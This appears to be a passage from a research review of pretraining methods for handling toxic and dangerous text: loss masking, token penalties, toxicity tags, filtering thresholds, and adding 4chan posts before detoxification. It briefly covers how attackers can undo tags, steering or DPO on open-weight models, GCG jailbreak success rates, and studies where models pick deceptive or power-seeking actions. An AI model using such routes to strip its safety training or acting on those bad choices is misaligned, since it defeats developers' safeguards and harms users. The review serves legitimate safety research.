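The toxicity comparison was also uneven, because it set a strict filter against mild downweighting. The filter deleted three quarters of the documents, while the weights never fell below 0.37. If every toxic sentence had a reward of −1, a weight of 0.37 would lower an ideal model's average toxicity from 0.0141 to about 0.005. Matching conditional training would require a weight of about 0.08, or β of about 0.4. The researchers chose β by looking at both toxicity and general ability, so stronger downweighting may have done worse on balance in their runs. Even so, the result is little evidence of how a weight of 0.1 or 0.05 would perform in a run with the usual batch size.

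### Reading flagged text without predicting it

If weights apply to sentences within a document, lowering them all the way to zero gives loss masking. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, developed this idea under the name SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate). A classifier first labels each sentence, and all its tokens take the same label. The model then reads the whole document and minimises

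L = − Σ (unflagged tokens) log pₜ − Σ (flagged tokens) fₜ

In the masked version, fₜ = 0, so flagged tokens add nothing to the loss. In the unlikelihood version, fₜ = log(1 − pₜ), so the loss rises as the model gives flagged tokens more probability.

Suppose a moderator replies to a hateful forum post by banning its writer for a slur. The model learns to predict the reply but not the post, and detecting the slur in the post can help it predict the reply. The error on the reply changes how the model represents the words of the post, because the gradient flows back through the attention mechanism, which lets each token draw on earlier ones. The model learns little about a flagged passage if the text after it is unrelated.

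In theory, masking also helps with strongly leading prompts, where fractional weights on whole documents are weakest. A model trained with masking has hateful openings in its training context, but learns to continue them only with unflagged sentences. With a perfect classifier, the ideal model would therefore follow a hateful prompt with harmless text. Real classifiers miss some toxic sentences, and the model learns to imitate those.

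Wang and colleagues tested SLUNG on OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They chose it because its corpus, Dolma, had already been filtered for toxic text. Starting from the second-to-last checkpoint, they repeated the final 4 billion tokens of training but replaced about 5% of the text with Reddit documents. All of these documents had failed Dolma's toxicity filter, but 97 million of their 212 million tokens were in sentences that the classifier scored as harmless. Another 81 million were in sentences it scored as possibly toxic, and 34 million were in sentences it scored as definitely toxic.

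The researchers compared five models. The first was the original OLMo, with no Reddit text added. The second was trained normally on all the Reddit text, and the third only on its harmless sentences. The masked model received all the text as input, but its loss excluded the possibly and definitely toxic sentences. The unlikelihood model was penalised only for the definitely toxic sentences, because penalising the possibly toxic ones as well had slightly reduced its general performance.

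To measure recognition, Wang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, on 8,000 labelled comments from the CivilComments dataset and measured its AUC on 2,000 others. To measure harmful generation, they had each model continue 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of sentence openings, and scored the continuations with Perspective API.

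The original model produced the least toxic text but had the worst recognition. Normal training on all the Reddit text improved recognition but made the model much more toxic than any of the others. Both versions of SLUNG had better recognition than this model and produced far less toxic text. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the gain came from the toxic sentences rather than from familiarity with Reddit. Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions improved recognition for all of them, but the pattern stayed the same.

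These results are good evidence that a model can learn to recognise toxic text without learning to predict it. They also weaken the case for giving flagged sentences a fractional weight, because models trained with masking recognised toxic text at least as well as those trained with full weight. But the experiment tested no weights between zero and one and covered only the last few billion tokens of training. A probe also measures only whether information about toxicity is present in the activations, and a chatbot might not use that information when answering.

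In shorter runs of a billion tokens, Wang and colleagues varied the amount of toxic text from 20 million to 320 million tokens. More toxic text improved recognition with both normal training and masking. It also made both models more toxic, though much less so with masking. The unlikelihood version did well with small amounts of toxic text and benefited less from large ones.

In another test, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo on invented biographies of authors and masked the authors' names. When asked about an author, the masked model gave a name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after normal fine-tuning. It answered 20.8% of questions fully correctly, compared with 28.2% after normal fine-tuning and 3.5% for the original model. The masked model therefore learned most of the facts that normal fine-tuning taught, even though it rarely wrote the names. This is the desired result for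 moderation, but it could be a problem for weapons instructions, because if a filter misses some sentences of a protocol, the model can still learn them, using the masked parts as context. Rathi and Radford have tested masking as a way to remove medical knowledge.

### The cost of a penalty

Masking and the unlikelihood penalty both left perplexity on Dolma text unchanged, at about 10.8. On harmless Reddit text that the models had not seen, masking lowered perplexity from the original model's 18.78 to 17.14. The penalty lowered it only to 17.91, just over half as much. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty pushes the model away from anything that resembles Reddit, including its harmless text.

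The unlikelihood penalty, −log(1 − p), trains the model to lower the probability p that it gives a token. The strength of this push is the penalty's gradient with respect to the token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into p. That gradient equals p, so the penalty pushes hardest against the tokens with the highest probability. Many of those are ordinary words such as "the" or "of" that happen to be in a toxic sentence. A slur that already has a low probability gets almost no push.

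Another penalty does nearly the opposite. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, gave selected tokens a loss weight of −1, so that the training loss is

L = − Σ (unselected tokens) log pₜ + λ Σ (selected tokens) log pₜ, with λ = 1

The gradient of log p with respect to the token's logit is 1 − p, so the penalty pushes hardest against tokens that are already unlikely. It keeps pushing as p approaches zero, and the loss can fall without limit, so it matters which tokens are penalised. Coalson and colleagues penalised at most 2% of tokens.

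The researchers chose the tokens with influence functions, which estimate how giving a training example slightly more weight would change a model's output. Each token's score is how much training on it raises the likelihood of known toxic completions, minus the same effect for harmless completions. They took the top 1% of tokens, prioritizing documents with many of them, and added one neighbouring token on either side. The models had between 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters and trained for four passes over a billion tokens of web text. Models trained with the penalty produced up to ten times less toxic text than models with standard training.

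Coalson and colleagues had first tried deletion. When they removed the 10% of examples with the most influence on toxic output and retrained a small model, toxicity fell by at most 10%. Removing half the data reduced toxicity by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. These results don't show that a penalty works better than deletion, because the two experiments scored the data differently. The deletion experiment scored whole examples with a simpler formula that often picked out harmless words and punctuation. A fair comparison would delete the same tokens that were penalised in the other experiment.

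The researchers also found that their models did not form the internal representations of toxicity that they saw in models aligned after pretraining. They consider this an advantage because an attacker has nothing to reactivate. It might be a disadvantage for a moderator, whose model needs some representation of toxicity to recognise it. Wang and colleagues' unlikelihood model got better at recognising toxicity, so a penalty does not necessarily impair recognition, but the two methods penalise different tokens.

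### What masking leaves in place

A masked sentence still affects training because the model uses it as context when predicting later text. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, measured this effect by replacing about 10% of the tokens in a web corpus and training a GPT-2 model on 9 billion tokens. In some runs the wrong tokens were only prediction targets, in others only context, and in others both. Half of the experiments used random replacements, and the rest used words chosen by another language model that fitted the preceding text but not necessarily what came next.

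Random wrong tokens damaged the model's predictions on clean text more than plausible ones when the wrong tokens were only targets, but plausible ones did more damage when they were only context. Similarly, a reader finds a fluent but false sentence harder to ignore than gibberish. The pattern held for models from two other families and for sizes from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

Loss masking stops a model from being trained to predict a token, but the token still serves as context for later ones. Yuan and colleagues found that masking plausible wrong tokens did not reduce the damage they caused, even though the researchers knew exactly where the tokens were. Marking the same positions as unreliable with a flag in the input undid about 40% of the damage. Toxic text is useful as context because a SLUNG model learns from it to recognise insults, but false or misleading text can do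 harm there. Developers therefore have less reason to mask text flagged as wrong than text flagged as offensive, and may do better to delete the wrong text or mark it. However, the study did not include toxic text.

### Marking text as toxic

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues marked text with plain English sentences, in a larger experiment than the conditional training study from the same year. They trained models with up to 8.3 billion parameters from scratch on as many as 150 million samples of 2,000 tokens. They added a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" to the start of 90% of the samples that Perspective API scored at 0.5 or above, and a similar sentence describing the text as non-toxic to the start of 90% of those that scored below 0.1. The remaining 65% of samples had no tag.

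For comparison, a filtered model trained on a corpus in which harmless samples replaced the toxic 4.14%. The researchers then generated 25 continuations for each of about 100,000 prompts. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one continuation was toxic:

| Parameters | Standard | Filtered | Tagged, no tag on the prompt | Tagged, "non-toxic" tag on the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
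| 357 million | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 8.3 billion | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

The tagged models were much less toxic than the filtered ones when the prompt included the non-toxic tag, but slightly more toxic when it didn't. The benefit of tagging therefore depends on whoever writes the prompt adding the tag. A stricter filter, which replaced everything that scored above 0.35, narrowed the gap somewhat, reducing the share to 0.23 in the smallest model.

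Prabhumoye and colleagues also showed each model 32 posts labelled offensive or harmless and asked it to classify new ones. At 357 million parameters, the average AUC was close to the chance level of 50, with 50.0 for the standard model, 52.2 for the filtered one and 51.1 for the tagged one. At 1.3 billion parameters, scores ranged from 53.0 to 57.2, and no method was best in every run. The differences were clearest at 8.3 billion parameters, with 54.7 for standard training, 61.0 for filtering and 61.7 for tagging. Removing toxic samples therefore improved recognition, as did tagging them. This is evidence against the claim that a model must train on toxic text to recognise it, at least if the filter leaves plenty of milder text and the prompt supplies examples.

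In another test, deleting 2.5% of documents without replacing them reduced the bias-detection score by 8%. The researchers take this as a sign that deletion harms recognition. But the models had only 357 million parameters, and at that size the other scores were close to chance, so the drop could easily be noise.

More detailed tags worked less well. When the researchers gave the model the toxicity score to two decimal places, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell by 7%, compared with 36% when they used only two values, 0.1 and 0.5. Scores that precise split the corpus into many small groups, which may leave the model with too few examples of each to learn what the number means. Tagging more of the harmless text did help. In the smallest model, when the prompt carried the non-toxic tag, toxicity fell by 37% with 3.8% of samples tagged as non-toxic and by 59% with 31% tagged.

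Korbak and colleagues found that markers work better if they are present from the start. They switched standard models to conditional training 50% or 90% of the way through pretraining, and these models remained more toxic than the one trained with markers throughout. They also point to Google's PaLM 2, a much larger model, which got good results on toxicity with control tokens in only a fraction of its pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* later combined a tag for harmful text with rewritten data.

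### Tagged models can still write the text

Wang and colleagues object that tagging still trains the model to produce harmful text and then relies on a marker to suppress it. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that a user who adds the toxic tag will get toxic text. Korbak and colleagues said in LessWrong comments that their models also tended to write toxic text after the "bad" marker.

A tag helps an attacker more when it marks only toxic text. Korbak and colleagues put the "bad" marker on about 95% of sentences, so text with that marker was only about 5% more toxic on average than the corpus as a whole. An ideal model given the "bad" marker would therefore behave much like a standard model. Prabhumoye and colleagues used their toxic tag only for samples that scored 0.5 or above, so an attacker could use it to elicit toxic text much more directly. A broad "bad" category is safer in this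 respect but leaves fewer examples of the writing the developer wants.

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can add the good tag to every prompt and stop the model from generating the bad one. Korbak and colleagues did both in their tests. People who download an open-weight model, however, control the prompt themselves. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested deleting the bad tag from the model's vocabulary before release, so that an attacker would have to rediscover it. The researchers thought a developer could also block the corresponding direction in the model's activations. Neither step would remove what the model had learned, and an attacker could try to recover it by fine-tuning on a few toxic examples.

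Tagged text also affects how a model behaves without any tag. In Prabhumoye and colleagues' corpus, 4.1% of samples were toxic, but only 0.6% of the untagged ones were. An ideal model would treat an untagged prompt as the start of an untagged sample, so it would write toxic text much less often than a standard model. But the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell by only 5% to 13%. Some of those prompts are very likely to elicit toxic text, which makes a large improvement harder. Still, the models seem to have applied much of what they learned from the tagged samples to untagged ones as well.

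A much larger test of a related idea had a similar problem. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues, including Korbak, added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter base model from Nvidia's Nemotron family. The token stood for a "quarantine" context. They then continued training the model on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining data. The documents described AI systems that behave badly inside the quarantine context and normally outside it. Because the token was new, the model could learn its meaning only from these documents.

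The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives dangerous financial, medical or sporting advice, with instructions that placed the model in the quarantine context. When they tested it without the token, it gave risky advice in response to 21% of new questions, compared with 49% for a model that had the same instructions but had never read the synthetic documents. On six broader tests of bad behaviour, the average rate fell from 41% to 17%. The token therefore confined part of the bad behaviour to its context, while the model still picked up harmless habits from the same conversations, such as answering in German.

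However, the results did not hold up reliably for models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Even without the token, ordinary wording that resembled the fine-tuning instructions brought back some of the bad behaviour, so deleting or blocking the token would not have solved the problem. A simpler method, which instructs the model during fine-tuning to give harmful advice and drops the instruction afterwards, reduced risky advice more than the new token did. The experiment concerns bad behaviour that a model learns after pretraining, so it is only indirect evidence about tags on web text.

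## How exposure to toxic text affects recognition and detoxification

Masking, penalties and tags change how a model trains on toxic text. Other experiments change only how much toxic text the model sees. Longpre and colleagues removed it from web text in steps, while Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added it in steps. Neither group tested fractional weights on a fixed corpus, but their results show whether recognition and toxic output change at different rates as exposure changes. A fractional weight helps only if those rates differ.

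### Removing toxic text in steps

Longpre and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on filtered versions of the Pile and of C4 (without its usual word-list filter). They deleted documents whose Perspective toxicity score exceeded a threshold, which they lowered from 0.95 to 0.3 across versions. An inverse filter deleted the least toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06.

To test recognition, they fine-tuned each model on three datasets. Social Bias Frames contains posts labelled for offensiveness, Toxigen contains machine-generated statements about minority groups, and DynaHate contains posts that people wrote to fool a classifier. The table shows the average percentage change from a model trained on unfiltered C4:

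| Documents removed from C4 | Data left | Identifying toxic text | Generating toxic text | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 |

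Deletion reduced toxic generation much more than recognition. A threshold of 0.5 cut toxic generation by more than a third and recognition by only 1.8%, so downweighting the text instead of deleting it could have preserved little more recognition. C4's word list reduced recognition by the same amount but toxic generation by only 25.6%.

Only the strictest filter seriously reduced recognition, mostly on DynaHate. In that dataset's fourth round, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the Toxigen score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. Labelled examples therefore made up for most of what the filter removed, except on posts designed to evade detection. Those posts are a concern for forum moderators, whose users have the same incentive to evade a filter.

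The smaller differences may be noise, because Longpre and colleagues could train each model only once. Their Social Bias Frames score for unfiltered C4 is 91.2 in the toxicity-filter results and 93.1 in the quality-filter results, a larger gap than most of the filters produced. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, since recognition also declined steadily on the Pile, by 2.7% at the strictest threshold. They also used Perspective both to choose which documents to delete and to grade the models' output, which probably makes the reduction in toxic generation look larger than it is.

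Prabhumoye and colleagues' filter replaced only about 4% of the text and improved recognition in their largest model. At the nearest threshold in the study discussed here, 0.9, recognition fell by 0.9%, so the two studies hardly conflict.

### Less toxic text or just less text

A filter that deletes 39% of a corpus also leaves less text of every other kind to learn from, which Longpre and colleagues suggest may explain the decline in question answering. Their experiments on the Pile's sources suggest that a smaller corpus is not the only cause of the loss of recognition. When they removed code and mathematics, 80.9% of the Pile remained, recognition rose by 0.2% and toxic generation rose by 0.6%. When they instead removed documents with toxicity scores above 0.5, 80.7% remained, but recognition fell by 1.6% and toxic generation by 26.7%. The comparison is rough because code is a poor substitute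 for harmless prose.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) has a cleaner control, though it studied small models and measured social bias instead of recognition. Deleting the toxic or hateful sentences, 3.39% of the corpus, significantly reduced bias and slightly reduced general performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but reduced bias less. The drop in performance therefore came from losing text, toxic or not, and a developer could probably avoid it by adding other text. Rewriting the toxic sentences with a larger model slightly improved performance but reduced bias surprisingly little.

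### Toxic text is often well written

Longpre and colleagues' measurements help explain why quality filters often miss toxic text. In both of their corpora, highly toxic documents scored higher for quality than documents with low toxicity. Books partly explain this, because they combine careful editing with profanity and sex. The toxic documents in C4 were also about 2.5 times as long as average, so deleting them removes a larger share of the text than of the documents.

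The quality classifier, which Google had used for its PaLM model, gives higher scores to text that resembles Wikipedia and books. Keeping only the highest-scoring 46% of C4 improved recognition of toxic text by 1.8% and increased toxic generation by 9.6%. Milder quality filters also increased toxic generation, by 7% to 11%. But deleting the best documents instead of the worst increased toxic generation by 9.7%, so it does not simply rise with text quality.

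Removing sources from the Pile had similarly mixed effects. Removing books reduced toxic generation by 6.2%, toxicity recognition by 1.3% and question-answering performance by 2.7%. Removing Wikipedia, only about 2% of the Pile, increased toxic generation by 4.2%. Downweighting low-quality pages may therefore raise the share of toxic text without the developer noticing, and deleting toxic pages also removes some good writing.

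### The inverse filter

The inverse filter, which gives the most harmless documents a weight of zero and all others a weight of one, produced the best recognition scores on every test. Longpre and colleagues recommend it to developers who mainly want to identify toxic text.

Removing documents with extremely low toxicity scores, which made up 7.8% of the data, raised toxic generation by 15.6%. This increase is surprisingly large, because the deletion multiplied the share of the remaining data by only 1/0.922, or about 1.08. Documents with toxicity scores above 0.3, for example, went from 39% of the corpus to about 43%. Perhaps documents with extremely low scores have an unusually strong calming effect on a model's style, or perhaps a second training run would have shown a smaller increase.

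Longpre and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritize the model's ability to recognize toxic text during pretraining and reduce its toxic output afterwards, but they did not test whether this reduction would work on a model that had seen more toxic text. Li and colleagues tested this, and they had a theoretical reason to expect the reduction to work better on such a model.

### Why exposure might make toxicity easier to remove

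A network represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, its activations, which one can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in that space. If a network has learned more concepts than it has dimensions, their directions cannot all be perpendicular, so some of them overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Li and colleagues measure how much concept i overlaps with the others by its entanglement:

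Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ is a vector of length one that points in the concept's direction. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. Suppose a network has to fit three concepts into two dimensions. If it spaces their lines evenly, 60 degrees apart, each concept has an entanglement of 0.5. If it places the lines at 0, 20 and 100 degrees, the third concept has an entanglement of only 0.17, but the first two have 0.94. With N concepts in M dimensions, the highest entanglement in the set can never be lower than

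√[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)]

Entanglement matters for steering, in which a developer pushes a model's activations away from the toxicity direction as it generates text. If that direction has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech, each unit of push away from toxicity also moves the activations 0.8 units away from informal speech. The developer can push harder without disturbing much else if the toxicity direction overlaps little with other directions.

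Li and colleagues first tested the idea on tiny transformers with four dimensions. The training data came from three artificial sources with four patterns each. For twelve patterns in four dimensions, the formula gives a minimum entanglement of 0.43. When one source supplied much less data than the others, its patterns were more entangled. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the average for the other patterns, about 0.8. By analogy, filtering a corpus would make toxicity a rare pattern that shares its direction with something unrelated.

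Work on factual knowledge also links frequency to simpler representations. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often pairs such as a country and its largest city appeared together in training data, and tested whether a single linear formula could turn a model's representation of any country into that of its largest city. The correlation between frequency and the success of such formulas was 0.82. The formulas worked reliably once a relation's pairs appeared together about 1,000 times on average for a model with 7 billion parameters, and about 4,000 times for one with 1 billion. If toxicity behaves like these facts, larger models may need fewer examples to form a simple representation of it.

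### Adding 4chan posts to clean text

For their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained OLMo-1B models on about 20 billion tokens of C4. They added posts from the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan at levels from 0% to 25%, in steps of 5%, and trained each version with two random seeds. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) calls the board notorious for racist, sexist and often obscene remarks. Every version had the same amount of C4 text, which avoids the main weakness of the filtering experiments.

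General ability barely changed. The average score on eight benchmarks was 0.51 or 0.52 for every version. When Li and colleagues compared models trained on equal numbers of tokens, accuracy on the MMLU exam rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%.

The researchers gave each model four examples and asked whether new Toxigen statements were toxic. Models recognized toxicity better as the share of 4chan text in their pretraining data grew. The researchers also trained a linear probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads. They trained the probes on human toxicity labels for four fifths of 8,960 Toxigen statements and tested them on the rest. Average accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. The difference is small, but the model with 4chan text also had more heads with especially high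 accuracy, which matters because steering uses only the best 30.

The experiment had no control using harmless forum posts, so familiarity with informal writing could explain part of the gain. Wang and colleagues' Reddit experiment, in which harmless sentences alone did not improve recognition, makes this explanation less likely.

### Detoxifying the models

Li and colleagues then tried to make the models less toxic. They used a prompt that asked for respectful output, three strengths of steering, ordinary fine-tuning on instructions, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. Each model continued 3,000 prompts from Toxigen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scored the results from 0 to 100. The loss columns show how badly the model predicted ordinary web text, so lower is better throughout:

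| Treatment | Toxigen, no 4chan | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
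| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model before treatment and less toxic after every treatment. The DPO result is especially useful evidence because DPO is a common post-training method and does not depend on finding a toxicity direction. DPO lowered the clean model's Toxigen score by 2.5 points and the 4chan model's by 22. Fine-tuning left the two models only 1.7 points apart, which could easily be noise with two seeds.

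The loss figures fit the superposition argument less well. If toxicity were less entangled in the model trained on 4chan posts, steering should have done less damage to its other abilities. But strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model, which multiplied their perplexities by about 1.8 and 1.3. The same setting may alter a model more if its toxicity direction is more pronounced, so comparing the models at similar losses is fairer. With medium steering, the 4chan-trained model had a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 with strong steering. It was far less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). A more convincing result is that the 4chan-trained model with weak steering had lower toxicity on both tests, and a lower loss, than the clean model with medium steering.

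Adding more 4chan text improved detoxification only up to a point. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text. With DPO, the Toxigen score fell from 38.9 with no 4chan text to 33.9 at 5%, 27.5 at 10% and 26.9 at 15%, then rose to 29.3 at 20%. Li and colleagues expect the best share to differ for other models and advise developers to find it by experiment.

GCG is an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of requests against the clean model and 82% against the model trained with 10% 4chan text. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%. The gap between the models with strong steering was 15 of 200 requests, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in eight if the models were equally vulnerable. These results are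 therefore only weak evidence that toxic pretraining text protects a model against attacks.

### When someone undoes the treatment

Without detoxification, the 4chan-trained model's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts was nearly 50% higher than the clean model's. Steering, like a tag on the prompt, works only while someone applies it, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave it out and get the more toxic version.

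DPO changes the model's parameters, so an attacker has to train the model further to undo it, which may be fairly easy. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes experiments by Ji and colleagues in which aligned models tended to return to their pretrained behaviour, and models with more aligned training deteriorated faster when fine-tuned on bad examples. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a similar pattern after fine-tuning on insecure code. The fine-tuned model assigned a harmful answer about the same probability as the original base model did, which suggests that the fine-tuning had eroded the training done after pretraining and exposed older behaviour. If the 4chan-trained model reverted in the same way, it would revert to worse behaviour than the clean model's.

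The return may not be complete, however. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained a model on positive film reviews and then trained it in the opposite direction until its behaviour matched the base model's again. The retrained model still gave each token of the positive reviews up to about 13% more probability than the base model did. Li and colleagues did not retrain their detoxified models, so it is unclear how much toxicity would have returned.

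A developer can also suppress toxicity during pretraining instead of removing it later. Coalson and colleagues report that their penalty on selected tokens reduced toxicity by up to three times as much as DPO and other methods applied to finished models. They did not add toxic text before applying DPO, so they did not test Li and colleagues' combination. Still, their result shows that suppressing toxicity during pretraining is a strong alternative to adding toxic text and detoxifying the model afterward, especially for a developer who cannot control what happens to a model after release.

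### Larger models and other harms

The closest test on a larger scale concerns a different kind of harmful text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and varied how much the text said about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. One version used ordinary web text, and another left out most discussion of AI. Other versions added synthetic documents about badly behaved or well-behaved AI, which made up about 1% of the training text. The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, before and after identical post-training. The table gives the percentage of bad choices:

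| Training text | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 33.5 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 30.9 | 27.7 |
| Bad examples added throughout | 50.8 | 20.9 |
| Bad examples added only in mid-training | 67.2 | 42.3 |
| Bad examples added only at the very end | 73.5 | 42.6 |
| Good examples added throughout | 9.2 | 9.3 |

Like Li and colleagues' 4chan-trained model, the model that saw bad examples throughout training did worse than the unfiltered and filtered models before post-training and better than both afterwards. Models that saw bad examples only near the end did worse than both at each stage. They saw about a tenth as many bad examples in total, so the harm did not come from greater exposure. The weight on harmful text may therefore need to be lowest in the final stages of training.

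Tice and colleagues trained each model once and could not fully explain the pattern. The model trained with bad examples throughout unexpectedly improved early in mid-training, even though its training data still included more of them. Each synthetic document also explained why the AI had rejected the other action, which raw web text rarely does. Adding good examples gave the best results, and also filtering the data made little difference after post-training.

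Their models also held up better under further training than the work on reversion would suggest. After another 728 million tokens of harmless fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and Python code, they made about as many bad choices as before. The researchers did not deliberately try to undo the post-training, as an attacker would.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, starting with safe text only. At different points they introduced rewritten versions of harmful pages, examples of refusals and, in some runs, a token that marks harmful text. The earlier they did so, the better a linear probe could separate safe from harmful text. The improvement was slight without the marker and clearer with it, perhaps because the model learns to predict the marker as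 a label. The result supports early exposure to harmful subjects, but the rewritten pages explained the danger, so it provides little evidence on whether to keep hateful posts in their original form.

### From exposure to weights

Li and colleagues' runs come close to testing sampling weights. The version with 10% 4chan text has the same C4 text as the version with 25%, but between a third and two fifths as many 4chan posts. A developer who treated the 25% version as the full corpus would get roughly the same mix by sampling its 4chan posts with a weight in that range. DPO worked better at this weight than with deletion or with a weight of about 0.8. But every post had the same weight regardless of its toxicity score, and the models given more 4chan text also trained for longer.

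Toxic text makes up far less than 10% of ordinary corpora. Mendu and colleagues' classifier prompt labelled 2.1% of C4 pages as toxic. To reach 10% in such a corpus, a developer would have to raise the weight of the toxic pages to about 5, whereas a weight of 0.2 would move their share further from 10%. One experiment with small models, a short training run and an extreme source is too little evidence to recommend that increase. A typical toxic web page probably contains less concentrated hatred than a thread from 4chan's politics board.

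Longpre and colleagues' thresholds are more relevant to ordinary web text. Deleting documents that scored between 0.5 and 0.9 reduced toxic generation by 26 percentage points and recognition by only 0.9. Deleting those between 0.3 and 0.5 reduced toxic generation by another 17 points but recognition by 3.4. A developer who cares about recognition could therefore give low weights to documents scoring above 0.5 and leave milder text at full weight. This is a hypothesis that still needs testing, because the study used only one training run per threshold.

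A larger uncertainty is whether the share or the amount of toxic text matters. In Li and colleagues' best runs, toxic text made up 10% of the data, or about 2 billion tokens. In the earlier example based on Beam's corpus, a weight of 0.1 still left nearly 24 billion tokens of hateful text. Merullo and colleagues' thresholds are numbers of examples, and the formulas appeared once a model had seen enough of them, whether early or late in training. If toxicity works the same way, a developer with a huge corpus can downweight toxic text heavily and lose little recognition. In the toy experiment, however, concepts competed for a limited number of directions, so a concept's share of the data might matter however large the corpus is. Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text fixed, so the share and the amount of toxic text rose together and their effects can't be separated.

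## Removing dangerous knowledge

Text about making a pathogen more dangerous differs from hateful posts because its danger lies in facts that a model is unlikely to work out for itself. A model may also recognise that a question concerns dangerous virology without knowing the answer, which would weaken the main reason for keeping such text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. *Deep Ignorance* likewise suggests that filtering works better against precise knowledge than against tendencies such as toxicity.

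Deletion can also damage neighbouring subjects. The knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make biological weapons, as Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). Dangerous text could be given a fractional weight instead, but if a few examples are enough for a model to learn from, a small weight preserves a dangerous procedure just as it preserves the ability to recognise hatred. The studies below compare deletion with full exposure, or test related methods that penalise the text or confine what the model learns from it. None of them tested fractional weights on dangerous text.

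### Filtering out biological threats

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. To filter the corpus, they had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. Documents containing at least two of these terms went to a classifier trained on 198,184 labelled examples to distinguish threat-related biology from other text. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two terms and skipped the classifier, so filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

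The strong filter used only the word list. It deleted 8.4% of documents from the main corpus and 9.4% from the last 50 billion tokens, which included extra text on specialised subjects. The weak filter treated the main corpus the same way but added the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens, and deleted 5.0% of documents there. The researchers replaced those documents with others that the word list had flagged and the classifier had cleared, so that the training data still contained a similar amount of science.

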